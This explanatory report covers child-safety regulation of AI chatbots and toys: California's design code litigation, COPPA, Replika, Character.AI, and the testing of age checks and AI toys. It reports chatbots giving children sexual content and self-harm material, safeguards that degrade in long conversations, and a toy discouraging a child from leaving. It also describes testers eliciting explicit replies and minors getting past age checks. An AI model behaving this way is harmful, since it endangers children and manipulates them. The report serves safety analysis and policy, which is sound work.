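California passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. Before offering a new online product that children were likely to use, a company had to assess it against eight factors, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". It then had to write a timed plan to reduce any risk it found before children got access. The law applies only to businesses whose revenue or trade in personal data exceeds a threshold, so it would not cover most two-person companies.

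NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued in December 2022. A district court blocked the whole law in September 2023. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit kept the block on the required assessment and sent most of the rest back for reconsideration in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024).

The judges treated a risk report as a question of free speech for two reasons. The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship, and the law made companies give the state their opinions on what might harm children. The judges held that keeping the reports confidential made no difference. The law also made companies act on those opinions by limiting what children could see, which in the judges' view made them censors for the state.

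California replied that the assessment was about data practices and had nothing to do with content, but its own example undermined this. In the example, a pupil researches eating disorders for a school project, and the service's profiling then shows her more material on the subject. To assess that risk, the company has to decide which of this material is harmful. People disagree about that, and some of the material might help her.

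The court applied strict scrutiny because the law compelled opinions on controversial subjects. Under that standard, a state must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. The court thought California could have encouraged voluntary content filters, taught parents and children to use them, and relied on existing criminal law.

That reasoning is most persuasive for services that carry other people's posts. The developer of a children's chatbot already decides what it may tell a 13-year-old about dieting, usually in written instructions to the model, so a duty to record the risks would add less to what the developer already does. But the duty would still compel the developer to express an opinion, and neither appeal ruling addresses chatbots.

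The court left open whether a state could require a risk assessment limited to features that prolong children's use of a product, or to the collection of their sensitive data. According to the National Law Review, 18 of the 20 state consumer privacy laws at the time required assessments for certain high-risk uses of data, and the judges called it misguided to think that their ruling threatened such schemes elsewhere.

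In March 2025 the district court blocked California's whole law again. The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) lifted most of that order in March 2026, including the block on the age-estimation requirement, which companies can avoid by giving every user a child's protections. Four restrictions on the use of children's data and a ban on manipulative design stayed blocked because the court found their wording too vague. For example, "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being might cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings.

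The judges also rejected "best interests of children" as a test. A family court can apply that phrase because it is considering one child and knows the facts of her life, but a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use the product. British regulators use the phrase in a less demanding way, as a consideration to weigh. Still, the judges' criticism is a good reason not to make it the standard for passing a gate.

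NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked, while EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, stresses in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that parts of the law can take effect. Both accounts are accurate, since the court lifted the order against the law as a whole but kept it for most of the provisions on appeal. All of these rulings are preliminary, and by June 2026 the case was back in the district court, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy 2026* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California had agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the litigation, and thought the law might stay unenforceable for some time.

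For now, Maryland's code still requires an assessment, and it also calls for companies to consider children's best interests. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Advances Free Speech Challenge to Maryland 'Kids Code'* (2025) reports that a judge let NetChoice's challenge proceed but left the law in effect while it continues.

### Vermont and Nebraska

Vermont and Nebraska both passed children's design codes in 2025 that do not require a risk report. EPIC says they also avoid the terms the court found vague in California's law. South Carolina's code took effect on 5 February 2026, and NetChoice sued four days later, so careful drafting does not prevent lawsuits.

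Nebraska's code has applied since 1 January 2026 and is aimed at larger companies, such as those with more than $25 million in annual revenue or personal data on at least 50,000 people. These companies must give minors and parents tools to limit features such as notifications and endless feeds. Most small developers can ignore the code until they grow, though a free app could reach 50,000 users long before it makes any money.

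Vermont's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general must issue rules on age checks and banned design practices by then, and nobody had challenged the law in court by mid-July 2026, according to Ungovr's *Vermont* (2026). The law appears to have no minimum revenue, and Loeb & Loeb think it may apply even if only 2% of a company's audience is under 18. At that level, it could cover the founders' insomnia chatbot if six of 300 users were under 18.

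Vermont's law also deals more directly with how children fare. It prohibits companies from using minors' data or designing products in ways that foreseeably cause minors emotional distress or compulsive use. But the content a minor views cannot establish distress or compulsive use under the law. It is unclear whether a chatbot's reply counts as content, and a startup would be unwise to assume that it does.

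### Parental consent and security under COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the main federal law on children's data. It covers commercial services of any size that are directed at children under 13, or whose operators know they are collecting data from children under 13. ElizaChat's pupils in Highland Park were 13 and 14, so they were too old for COPPA to protect them.

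COPPA requires a company to get verifiable consent from a parent before it collects a child's personal information. In a pilot with 40 families, the company can use an approved method as simple as a form that the parent signs and returns. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, amended its rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Parents must now be able to consent to the service without letting the company share the data with third parties, unless the service needs that sharing to work. Sending a child's message to a model rented from a supplier, so that the model can reply, should qualify for that exception. In the Commission's view, letting the supplier train its models on the message does not qualify and needs separate consent.

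The amended rule also requires a written security programme that suits the company's size and the sensitivity of the data. The company must put someone in charge of the programme, assess the risks at least once a year, test its safeguards, and get written assurances from any other company that will receive the data. In a two-person firm, the person in charge will be a founder, and the most important assurance will come from the model's supplier.

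The data retention rule is more awkward for a developer running a gate, because the transcripts are the evidence that the product passed. Companies may keep children's information only as long as they reasonably need it, under a written retention policy, and never indefinitely. The developer can set a deletion date when she writes the gate, perhaps three months after the decision, and after that keep only the reviewers' counts and a description of each failure, with nothing that identifies the child.

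| Rule | Can it cover a two-person company? | Risk assessment before launch? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | Yes | Yes | In force |
| California's code | Only above a size threshold | Required, but blocked by the courts | Partly blocked |
| Vermont's code | Apparently yes | No | From 1 January 2027 |
| Nebraska's code | Only above a size threshold | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
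| COPPA | Yes, for under-13s | No, but a yearly security assessment | Main changes due by 22 April 2026 |

### Safe data and unsafe conversations

A chatbot could comply with almost all of these requirements and still tell a 14-year-old to cut 1,000 calories a day. Its developer might collect little data, encrypt it, delete it on time, set every default to high privacy and get a signed consent form from each parent, but none of these measures affects what the chatbot says about food. Parental consent is weak protection because parents usually have not seen the conversations and cannot predict them.

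In its Snap decision, the ICO took the view that "rights and freedoms" go beyond data protection, so a risk assessment must consider any harm the processing may cause. That includes harm from a chatbot's replies, because generating a reply from a child's message is processing. The fifth version of Snap's assessment accordingly listed harmful or misleading replies as a risk, along with teenagers relying on My AI for emotional support and becoming isolated. A British developer who leaves out such risks has probably not done the assessment properly.

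UK data protection law requires a developer only to consider the risk and respond to it, not to measure it or reach a pass mark. Snap rated the risk of its chatbot, My AI, showing teenagers age-inappropriate content as high before safeguards and medium after them, and the ICO made no finding on how often My AI gave a teenager a harmful reply. Another regulator, Ofcom, is mainly responsible for the safety of online content in Britain, under the Online Safety Act. As passed in 2023, the Act was written largely for search engines and services where users share content with one another, so a chatbot that talks to one child at a time could fall outside it.

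American regulators have less power to require a risk assessment before launch. Congress wrote COPPA to control the collection and use of children's data, so the Federal Trade Commission cannot use it to judge what a chatbot says. A state law that requires companies to assess harmful content conflicts with the California ruling. A school can still require such an assessment before buying the product, since the startup is free to sell elsewhere.

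The British template has a place where a developer can record the missing evidence. If she rates the chance of a harmful reply as "remote", she can define that as fewer than one conversation in 1,000, for example. By the rule of three, she would need about 3,000 independent conversations without a harmful reply to support that rating. A pilot of 100 conversations with no harmful replies would show only that the rate is probably below 3%, and that limit is too high to justify "remote" when the users are children.

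## Replika, Character.AI and the checking of users' ages

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend, partner or mentor, and their makers often say they are only for adults or older teenagers. Replika and Character.AI both opened to the public before they had any serious way to tell which users were children. Replika's maker added age checks after Italy's data protection regulator blocked the app in 2023. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, about a year after the family of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company.

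### Italy's order against Replika

The San Francisco company Luka promotes Replika as a way to lift users' mood, calm their anxiety and help them look for love. On 2 February 2023 the Italian regulator, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of anyone in Italy, and Luka blocked the app there. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), people signing up had to give only a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not block users even when they said they were under age, and it sent them replies unsuitable for children.

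Replika's stated age limits were inconsistent. The app stores rated it for people over 17. Luka's terms of service banned under-13s and required under-18s to get a parent's permission. Luka then told the regulator that it did not offer the service to minors. A developer can't test an age check until she has decided which age it should enforce.

The order covered adults too, partly because Luka could not tell them from children. A working age check might have let Luka keep its adult customers, which is relevant to a startup with only one product.

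In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka met six conditions. Two concerned the privacy policy and users' rights over their data. Luka reported in July that it had met all six, but the regulator's technical checks, described in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), found faults in its answers to the other four:

| Condition set in 2023 | What Luka said it had built | What the regulator found by April 2025 |
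|---|---|---|
| An age gate on every sign-up page | A date-of-birth question that admits only adults | Users could change the date afterwards without any check, so a child could enter her real age and keep her access |
| A cooling-off period after a refusal | A 24-hour block, using the account and a browser cookie | A child could get round it with a private browsing window and another email address, even a fictitious one |
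| A plan to keep out under-18s, possibly by analysing their language | Software that asks users to reconfirm their age if they identify themselves as minors | It reacted only to an unambiguous statement, and then asked the user to confirm being over 18 |
| A plan for letting users report inappropriate replies | Buttons for flagging replies | Users could flag replies, but the regulator could not tell what happened next |

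The regulator had asked for mechanisms and plans, which Luka could supply without keeping many children out. A condition about results, such as a limit on how many teenage testers could get in, would have been harder to satisfy. A tester using a private browsing window would have found the second fault in five minutes.

EDPB's *AI*, a summary of the case, gives the fine as €5 million. The Garante based its findings of infringement on the app as it was on 2 February 2023, and ordered Luka to fix the remaining faults within 30 days. Garante privacy's *AI*, the regulator's press release, reports a pending appeal and announces a new investigation into how Luka trained its model.

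Luka said Replika was for adults, and the Garante dropped an allegation about children's consent because Luka did not offer the service to children. But the Garante also held that collecting children's data was excessive, because a service meant for adults did not need it. Calling a product "adults only" can therefore free a European developer from a duty concerning children's consent but also require it to keep children from using the product.

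### Allegations and settlements at Character.AI

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021, according to The American Bazaar. Users can talk to characters that other users have made, including cartoon heroes, celebrities and supposed therapists. The service grew to more than 20 million monthly users, a figure that Kentucky's attorney general took from a third-party statistics site.

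In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued Character.AI for wrongful death. They alleged that he had formed a sexual and romantic relationship with one of its characters and that weak safeguards had contributed to his suicide. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company limited sexual dialogue with minors on the day of the lawsuit. It added a separate model for teenagers that December and activity reports for parents the following March.

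More families sued, and Character.AI settled several of the cases early in 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The settled cases ended without a verdict, so they will not establish whether the chatbot caused the deaths or whether better safeguards would have prevented them.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. The complaint alleges that the company marketed its product as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that some chatbots called themselves psychologists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found no court ruling on these claims. Other states have investigated and identified what they call potential violations, which are not findings of wrongdoing either.

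Developers can learn from Character.AI before any verdict is reached. Nobody disputes that large numbers of minors used the service, and the company imposed its strictest limit only after the service had been open to them for years.

### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit further, according to Fortune (2025). Sherwood News reports that some heavy teenage users got several extra weeks of hour-long chats to ease the transition. Gradual withdrawal was reasonable for teenagers who had grown attached to a character, though it gave the most attached users the longest exposure. A small company withdrawing a similar feature could have a person contact each of those users.

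Teenagers kept access to other parts of the service, including Stories, in which they choose how a plot develops. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes Stories as an effort to retain them. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, still sees a risk that young people will encounter unsuitable content on the platform.

The new rule depended on knowing who was under 18. In Britain users had to be 16 to open an account, but Hwb, a Welsh Government education site, warned that they entered their own date of birth and could easily make one up. Character.AI then added software that estimates age from login details, activity on the platform and signals from other companies. The software also considers the type of character a user chooses to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Some users have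 to send a government ID to a contractor, Persona, which PiunikaWeb (2025) says deletes it after a week.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. His praise carries some weight because he is unlikely to flatter Character.AI, but he was commenting on the announcement and had no results to judge.

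### What happened to the children's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale (Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the platform's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft sale contract omitted all nine conditions the states had set for users' data.

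Character.AI had more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). The states said the data for sale included conversations about self-harm and the risk scores Character.AI had given flagged users. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

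The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed on 13 November, less than three weeks before the auction, and offered more than $32 million. Character.AI now says that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

That exclusion is an improvement, but it protects only the children Character.AI has identified. If the 2.1 million are 95% of the minors on the platform, about 110,000 more are registered as adults, and their chats will go to the buyer with the adults'. Errors in an age check can therefore harm children long after they sign up. A startup can reduce this risk by deleting old conversations on a schedule, because a future owner can more easily ignore a promise than recover deleted data.

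### Three ways to check an age

The cheapest method is self-declaration, in which users enter a date of birth. Ofcom reported in 2024 that 22% of children aged 8 to 17 claimed to be 18 or over on social media. The share would probably be higher on an adults-only chatbot, because most social media platforms accept users from age 13, so a 15-year-old has less reason to lie there.

Age estimation guesses a user's age from their face or pattern of behaviour. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six face-based programs in 2024, their average error on a large set of visa photographs was about 3.1 years. Newer programs may do better, but an error of that size is a serious problem near the age limit. If errors follow a bell curve with that average size, a program would estimate a 17-year-old to be 18 or over about 40% of the time.

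Companies deal with this by setting the pass mark higher. If a user has to look at least 25, the same 17-year-old would get through only about 2% of the time. The program would also refuse about 78% of 22-year-olds and send them to another check.

That other check usually relies on an identity document. Software reads the birth date on a passport or driving licence and compares the photograph with a selfie. In a government-backed Australian trial in 2025, such checks were about 97% accurate on average. They can fail when a teenager borrows an older sibling's licence, and they shut out adults who have no ID. Some adults who want to talk about their loneliness will also refuse to provide a passport first.

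A single accuracy figure is not enough to choose a supplier, because it mixes two kinds of error. If 10% of applicants are minors, a check that admitted everyone would be 90% accurate. A developer should ask what share of minors the check lets in and what share of adults it blocks, with separate figures for 16- and 17-year-olds.

### An example with 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a companion app and 10% of them are minors, about the same share as among Character.AI's American accounts. Suppose also that the app's age check misses 5% of minors and wrongly blocks 3% of adults.

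| | Applicants | Admitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Adults | 9,000 | 8,730 | 270 |

This check is 96.8% accurate, but it lets in 50 children and turns away 270 adults. More than a fifth of the people it blocks are adults, so the company needs an appeal route, such as a document check. It also needs a plan for the 50 children who get through. If Character.AI applied the check to its 21 million American accounts, with the same error rates, it would admit 105,000 minors and block 567,000 adults.

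The 5% applies to one attempt. If a refused child can start again, as Replika's users could with a private window, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, then 14% of minors will get in within three tries (1 − 0.95³), or 143 children instead of 50. The figure for face estimation may be lower because repeated scans of the same face would give similar answers, but a child who borrows an older friend's face or ID has a much better chance than 5%. Limits on retries take little work to add and can matter as much as the choice of method.

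### What companion-chatbot laws require

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants, but has no exemption for small firms.

Under the law's one real precondition, an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services, and the operator must publish it. From July 2027, the operator must also report to the state each year how many crisis referrals it made. The law sets no standard for how well the protocol must work, so a weak one could technically comply.

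If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A startup that missed one reminder for each of 500 teenage users could owe at least $500,000 if all of them could show an injury.

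The word "knows" weakens the law, because an operator that never asks about age has fewer duties than one that does. Another California law, AB 1043, should narrow this gap. As signed in October 2025, it requires operating systems and app stores to pass an age bracket to app developers from 1 January 2027, and a developer who receives it counts as knowing the user's age range. The bracket is based on what the account holder enters when setting up the device, so it is still self-declared, though often by a parent.

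New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, covers users of all ages, so it does not depend on age checks. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, again with no exemption for small firms.

California's legislature also passed a much stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or causing other harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. He was probably right about the effect, since no small developer could prove that a generative chatbot will never give a harmful reply. A maximum rate of harmful replies would be a more workable standard.

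The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test for harm before and after release, enforce their age limits and make money from engagement. Luka, which makes Replika, was not among them. The Commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone, so an order is not evidence of wrongdoing. A two-person company could go through the same questions about its own product in a day and find out which ones it can't answer.

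### Is "adults only" a gate?

An adults-only rule is a gate if the product behaves differently for children. In early 2023 Replika kept talking to users who said they were minors, so its age limit was not a gate. By 2025 it had a gate, but a determined 14-year-old could get around it. Character.AI's ban goes further because it blocks anyone the company identifies as a minor from using the riskiest feature, but its value depends on how many minors the company misses and on whether the next owner keeps the ban.

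A small developer can measure how often her age check misses minors before she releases the product. She recruits 60 teenagers, mostly aged 16 and 17, with their parents' permission and pays them to try to get in by any method they like. They stop when they reach the first chat screen. If none succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate for teenagers who try equally hard. If ten succeed, she can fix the weaknesses they used.

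During a supervised pilot, reviewers can also look for children among the admitted users, since a 13-year-old is likely to mention homework or a teacher eventually. The developer might decide in advance to stop new sign-ups if more than three of the first 300 users appear to be minors. Reviewers should record these cases even when the conversation is harmless, because the age check has still failed.

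An age check needs to be stricter when the children it misses could come to more harm. The founders of the insomnia chatbot could give every user a child's protections, as the UK Children's Code allows, provided that their model supplier permits use by minors. Missing 50 children would then be a manageable problem. The developer of a sexual or romantic companion can't do that without changing what the product is, so she relies almost entirely on the age check. If she can afford only a date-of-birth box, she should not release the product.

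## AI toys and the rules set by model suppliers

An age check doesn't help the maker of a talking teddy bear, because the toy is meant for children. The toy's safety depends on its replies, which come from a language model that the toymaker usually rents. The model's supplier could enforce a deployment gate, because it can cut off the toymaker's access. In November 2025, OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a Singapore startup, after testers got its bear Kumma to discuss sexual fetishes. Kumma was back on sale within two weeks, running on another company's platform.

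### How PIRG tested Kumma

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reports on dangerous toys every year. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's first tests of AI toys. One of the four toys could not hold an internet connection, which left Kumma, Curio's stuffed rocket Grok and a small robot called Miko 3. The testers set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3. Kumma had no age setting and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default.

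The adult testers asked some questions that a small child might ask, such as where to find knives. Kumma suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and then recommended asking an adult. It also gave likely places for pills, matches and plastic bags. The other two toys refused to answer most of these questions, although Miko 3 suggested looking for matches in the kitchen drawer.

Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to steer away from sex and drugs. In chats lasting 10 minutes to an hour, Kumma did much worse. After talking about the cartoon Peppa Pig and ideas for a date, a tester mentioned "kink", and Kumma listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other long chats, it introduced explicit topics that the tester had not raised. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told The New York Times (*FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*)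 that the testers had used very basic prompts and no sophisticated hacking.

PIRG accepts that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way its testers did. The testers were also looking for faults, so their results can't show how often a child would hear such a reply. But a toy for small children should fail its gate if it gives even one.

### A week-long audit

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, Futurism reports. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then suspended sales of all its products and announced a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit".

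On 25 November FoloToy said on LinkedIn that it had completed "a full week of rigorous review" and testing, according to Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*. Two days later the bear was on sale again for the same $99. AFP found that FoloToy's website now described the bear as using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

A week is a short time to test for a fault that appears in long conversations. Two people testing one toy on one model for eight hours a day could hold 112 hour-long chats in a week. If none went wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.7%, by the rule of three. FoloToy may have tested faster with software, but its announcement doesn't explain how it tested. The announcement lists an internal audit, stronger content moderation and new safety rules, but gives no results or pass mark.

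The repair nevertheless seems to have worked. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families*, published about a month after the suspension, quotes PIRG's finding that Kumma was "better behaved" in a follow-up test. When PIRG tested toys again in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy deserves some credit for withdrawing its whole range, which it says neither of the other two companies did.

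Alilo, which makes a talking bunny for children as young as 3, made a similar promise. After PIRG found sexually explicit replies in December 2025, Alilo told NBC News that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review", but the bunny gave explicit replies again in the 2026 tests. Parents could not have known from the two companies' promises which one would fix its toy. Each company could have helped them by publishing its test questions, the number and length of the conversations, and every failure.

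### Why long conversations need their own test

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so a long chat that has drifted gradually gives it very different input from a single blunt question. Newer models may drift less, but in PIRG's 2026 tests, the safeguards on Alilo's bunny and a stuffed panda from GoLabs still became less reliable as the chats continued.

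A pilot made up mostly of short chats can miss harmful replies that become more likely as a conversation goes on. Suppose a toy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful reply on each of the first 20 turns, and a 1 in 200 chance on each turn after that. In a pilot of 300 ten-turn conversations, the developer has a 74% chance of seeing no harmful replies. But a child who talks to the toy for 120 turns has about a 40% chance of hearing at least one.

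The developer needs to count long conversations separately, as she would any subgroup of users. She needs about 300 long conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%. If one conversation in 20 lasts more than 20 minutes, she needs 6,000 conversations in total. With 40 children who each talk to the toy twice a day, that takes 75 days, and the conversations still aren't fully independent. Paid adult testers can supply long conversations sooner, but their speech will differ from a five-year-old's.

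A developer can save money by limiting the product to what the pilot has tested. If the longest well-tested conversations last 15 minutes, the toy can end each conversation after 15 minutes and erase its memory of it. The Miko 3 toy normally kept nothing from one prompt to the next. PIRG thought this might make it less engaging, but it left fewer ways for inappropriate topics to come up. The developer can raise the limit after another test.

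### What the suppliers require

OpenAI and Anthropic let outside developers build products for minors, but Google does not. Suppliers revise their terms often, so a developer should keep a dated copy of the terms in force when she built her product.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age for its own chatbot | 13 | 18 | Under 13 with an account that a parent manages |
| Developers' products for minors | Allowed | Allowed with extra safeguards | Prohibited |
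| Main duty on the developer | Keep minors safe and away from age-inappropriate content | Age checks, content filters, monitoring and a way to report problems | Keep the product away from under-18s |
| Question about minors at sign-up, March 2026 | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic's conditions are the most detailed. When it opened its models to children's products in 2024, it also required developers to tell users that the product uses AI and to state publicly that they comply with children's privacy law. It reserved the right to audit developers and suspend those who do not comply. These conditions describe what a developer must build but set no maximum rate of harmful replies.

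OpenAI's position is less clear. It told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet it has allowed several toymakers to put them in products for younger children. Its standard business terms in 2025 also told customers not to send it personal information about children under 13, which is difficult for a toymaker to guarantee when a four-year-old can tell the toy her name and address. A toy company's founder should get OpenAI's written permission before the pilot, because she cannot safely assume she has it based on the toys already on sale.

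For a report published in March 2026, PIRG tested how strictly suppliers check new developers. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that simulated a teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes. They also found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini, despite Google's ban.

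OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to detect harmful use. Those classifiers do not appear to have led it to suspend FoloToy before PIRG's warning.

### How a supplier could enforce a gate

A developer's software sends the supplier a key, a kind of password, with every request. The supplier can revoke access, as OpenAI did with FoloToy, but it could also use the key to control the size of a pilot. If a child sends about 40 messages a day, a daily limit of 2,000 messages restricts the pilot to about 50 children. The supplier could raise the limit once the developer submits test results that meet a published standard. This would also help a small company, which would learn what the supplier expects before manufacturing 5,000 toys.

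To do this, the supplier has to know which keys belong to children's products. It can ask at sign-up and also look for companies that lie. Developers usually send the model standing instructions with each message, and software can easily spot instructions to act as a teddy bear for a five-year-old.

The supplier sees only the text that passes through its model. It can't see the recommended age on the toy's box or tell whether a parent is in the room. If the toymaker has its own filter, the supplier also can't tell whether the child ever heard a bad reply. It might therefore suspend a careful company whose filter caught every bad reply, or miss a careless one because its toy's replies would seem normal in a conversation with an adult. Before raising a limit, the supplier would need to test the finished toy or pay someone independent to do so.

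The threat of suspension is also weaker if the developer can switch to another supplier. FoloToy moved to Coze in under two weeks, and says its toys do not rely on any single model provider. In March 2026 it still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, though OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. The claim may have been false, or FoloToy may have regained access under another name. A developer who downloads an open-weight model and runs it herself doesn't need an API key, so no supplier can switch her product off.

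FoloToy argues that keeping its safety rules separate from the model protects children whichever model is running. This is sensible, but the developer still has to test the rules with each model. When PIRG switched Kumma from GPT-4o to a model from the French company Mistral, the bear gave especially detailed instructions for lighting a match. A developer who wants a backup supplier should put the backup model through the same gate before she needs it. Otherwise, if her main supplier suspends her access, she will have to choose between turning off every toy and switching the children to an untested model.

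### App stores and retailers

App stores mostly check the phone app that a parent uses to set up the toy. Apple gives each app an age rating based on the developer's answers to a questionnaire, and since 2025 has told developers to consider what a chatbot in the app might produce. It sets tighter limits on advertising, tracking and outside links for apps in its Kids category. Google Play has a separate policy for apps aimed at children, and requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. Either store can remove an app, but its reviewers may never hear the toy speak. Kumma's owners could also change its model through a web page, which app stores don't control.

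A retailer can inspect the finished product by buying a toy and talking to it for an hour. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged in November 2026. On 23 November, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site. Many of the listings promoted toys for children as young as 3 but gave an age setting of 16 to 18.

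Amazon has since removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko, Curio and Alilo. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that brands must now get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. This could become a much stronger gate than any supplier's terms, because many small toymakers depend on Amazon for sales. But Fairplay, the children's advocacy group that helped organise the letter, says it is unclear how approval will work. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, reports that eBay had not followed Amazon by 2 December. A company can also still sell from its own website, as FoloToy did with Kumma.

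### California's moratorium

California has gone further than any retailer with SB 867, a temporary ban on toys that include companion chatbots. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), prohibits anyone from making or selling these toys until 1 January 2031. It defines a toy as a product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16, so a seller can't avoid the ban by labelling a toy "16+" while promoting it for toddlers.

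The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. A toy that answers questions about dinosaurs and remembers nothing afterwards may fall outside it, because it can't sustain a relationship. This could push makers towards safer designs, but the boundary is uncertain. Miko 3 had little memory, yet it told a tester it would "feel very sad" if they went away.

The bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, called it a pause that gives the state time to get protections right, according to his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. According to a committee analysis by the California Legislature, the state's retailers' association and a civil justice group opposed the bill.

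Critics of AI toys object that the toys can give harmful replies and that even a polite toy may harm a child's development. Better filters would address only the first objection. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) reports that in tests of three toys with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, 27% of the outputs were unsuitable for children despite the makers' safeguards. On development, the researcher Dana Suskind argues in The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* that a toy with instant answers may do the imaginative work that a child would otherwise do in pretend play, though she says nobody yet knows the consequences.

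Curio answers that it has "meticulously designed" its safeguards and that parents can monitor conversations. FoloToy says that a toy should support curiosity and learning under adult guidance, and that responsible companies should not wait for regulation. PIRG acknowledges that chatbots may help children learn, and cites a study in which a chatbot improved results in primary school English classes. But it adds that researchers see a need for specialised systems, unlike the general-purpose chatbots in the toys it tested.

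A developer can test for some of the less obvious harms before release. For example, testers can tell the toy "I have to go now" in 100 different conversations and count the replies that discourage them from leaving. Miko 3 would have failed this test. Harm to imagination or friendship could take years to appear, and no small company's pilot will measure it. That is the best argument for a moratorium on AI toys for three-year-olds, but it is weaker for 15-year-olds, whom the law treats the same way.

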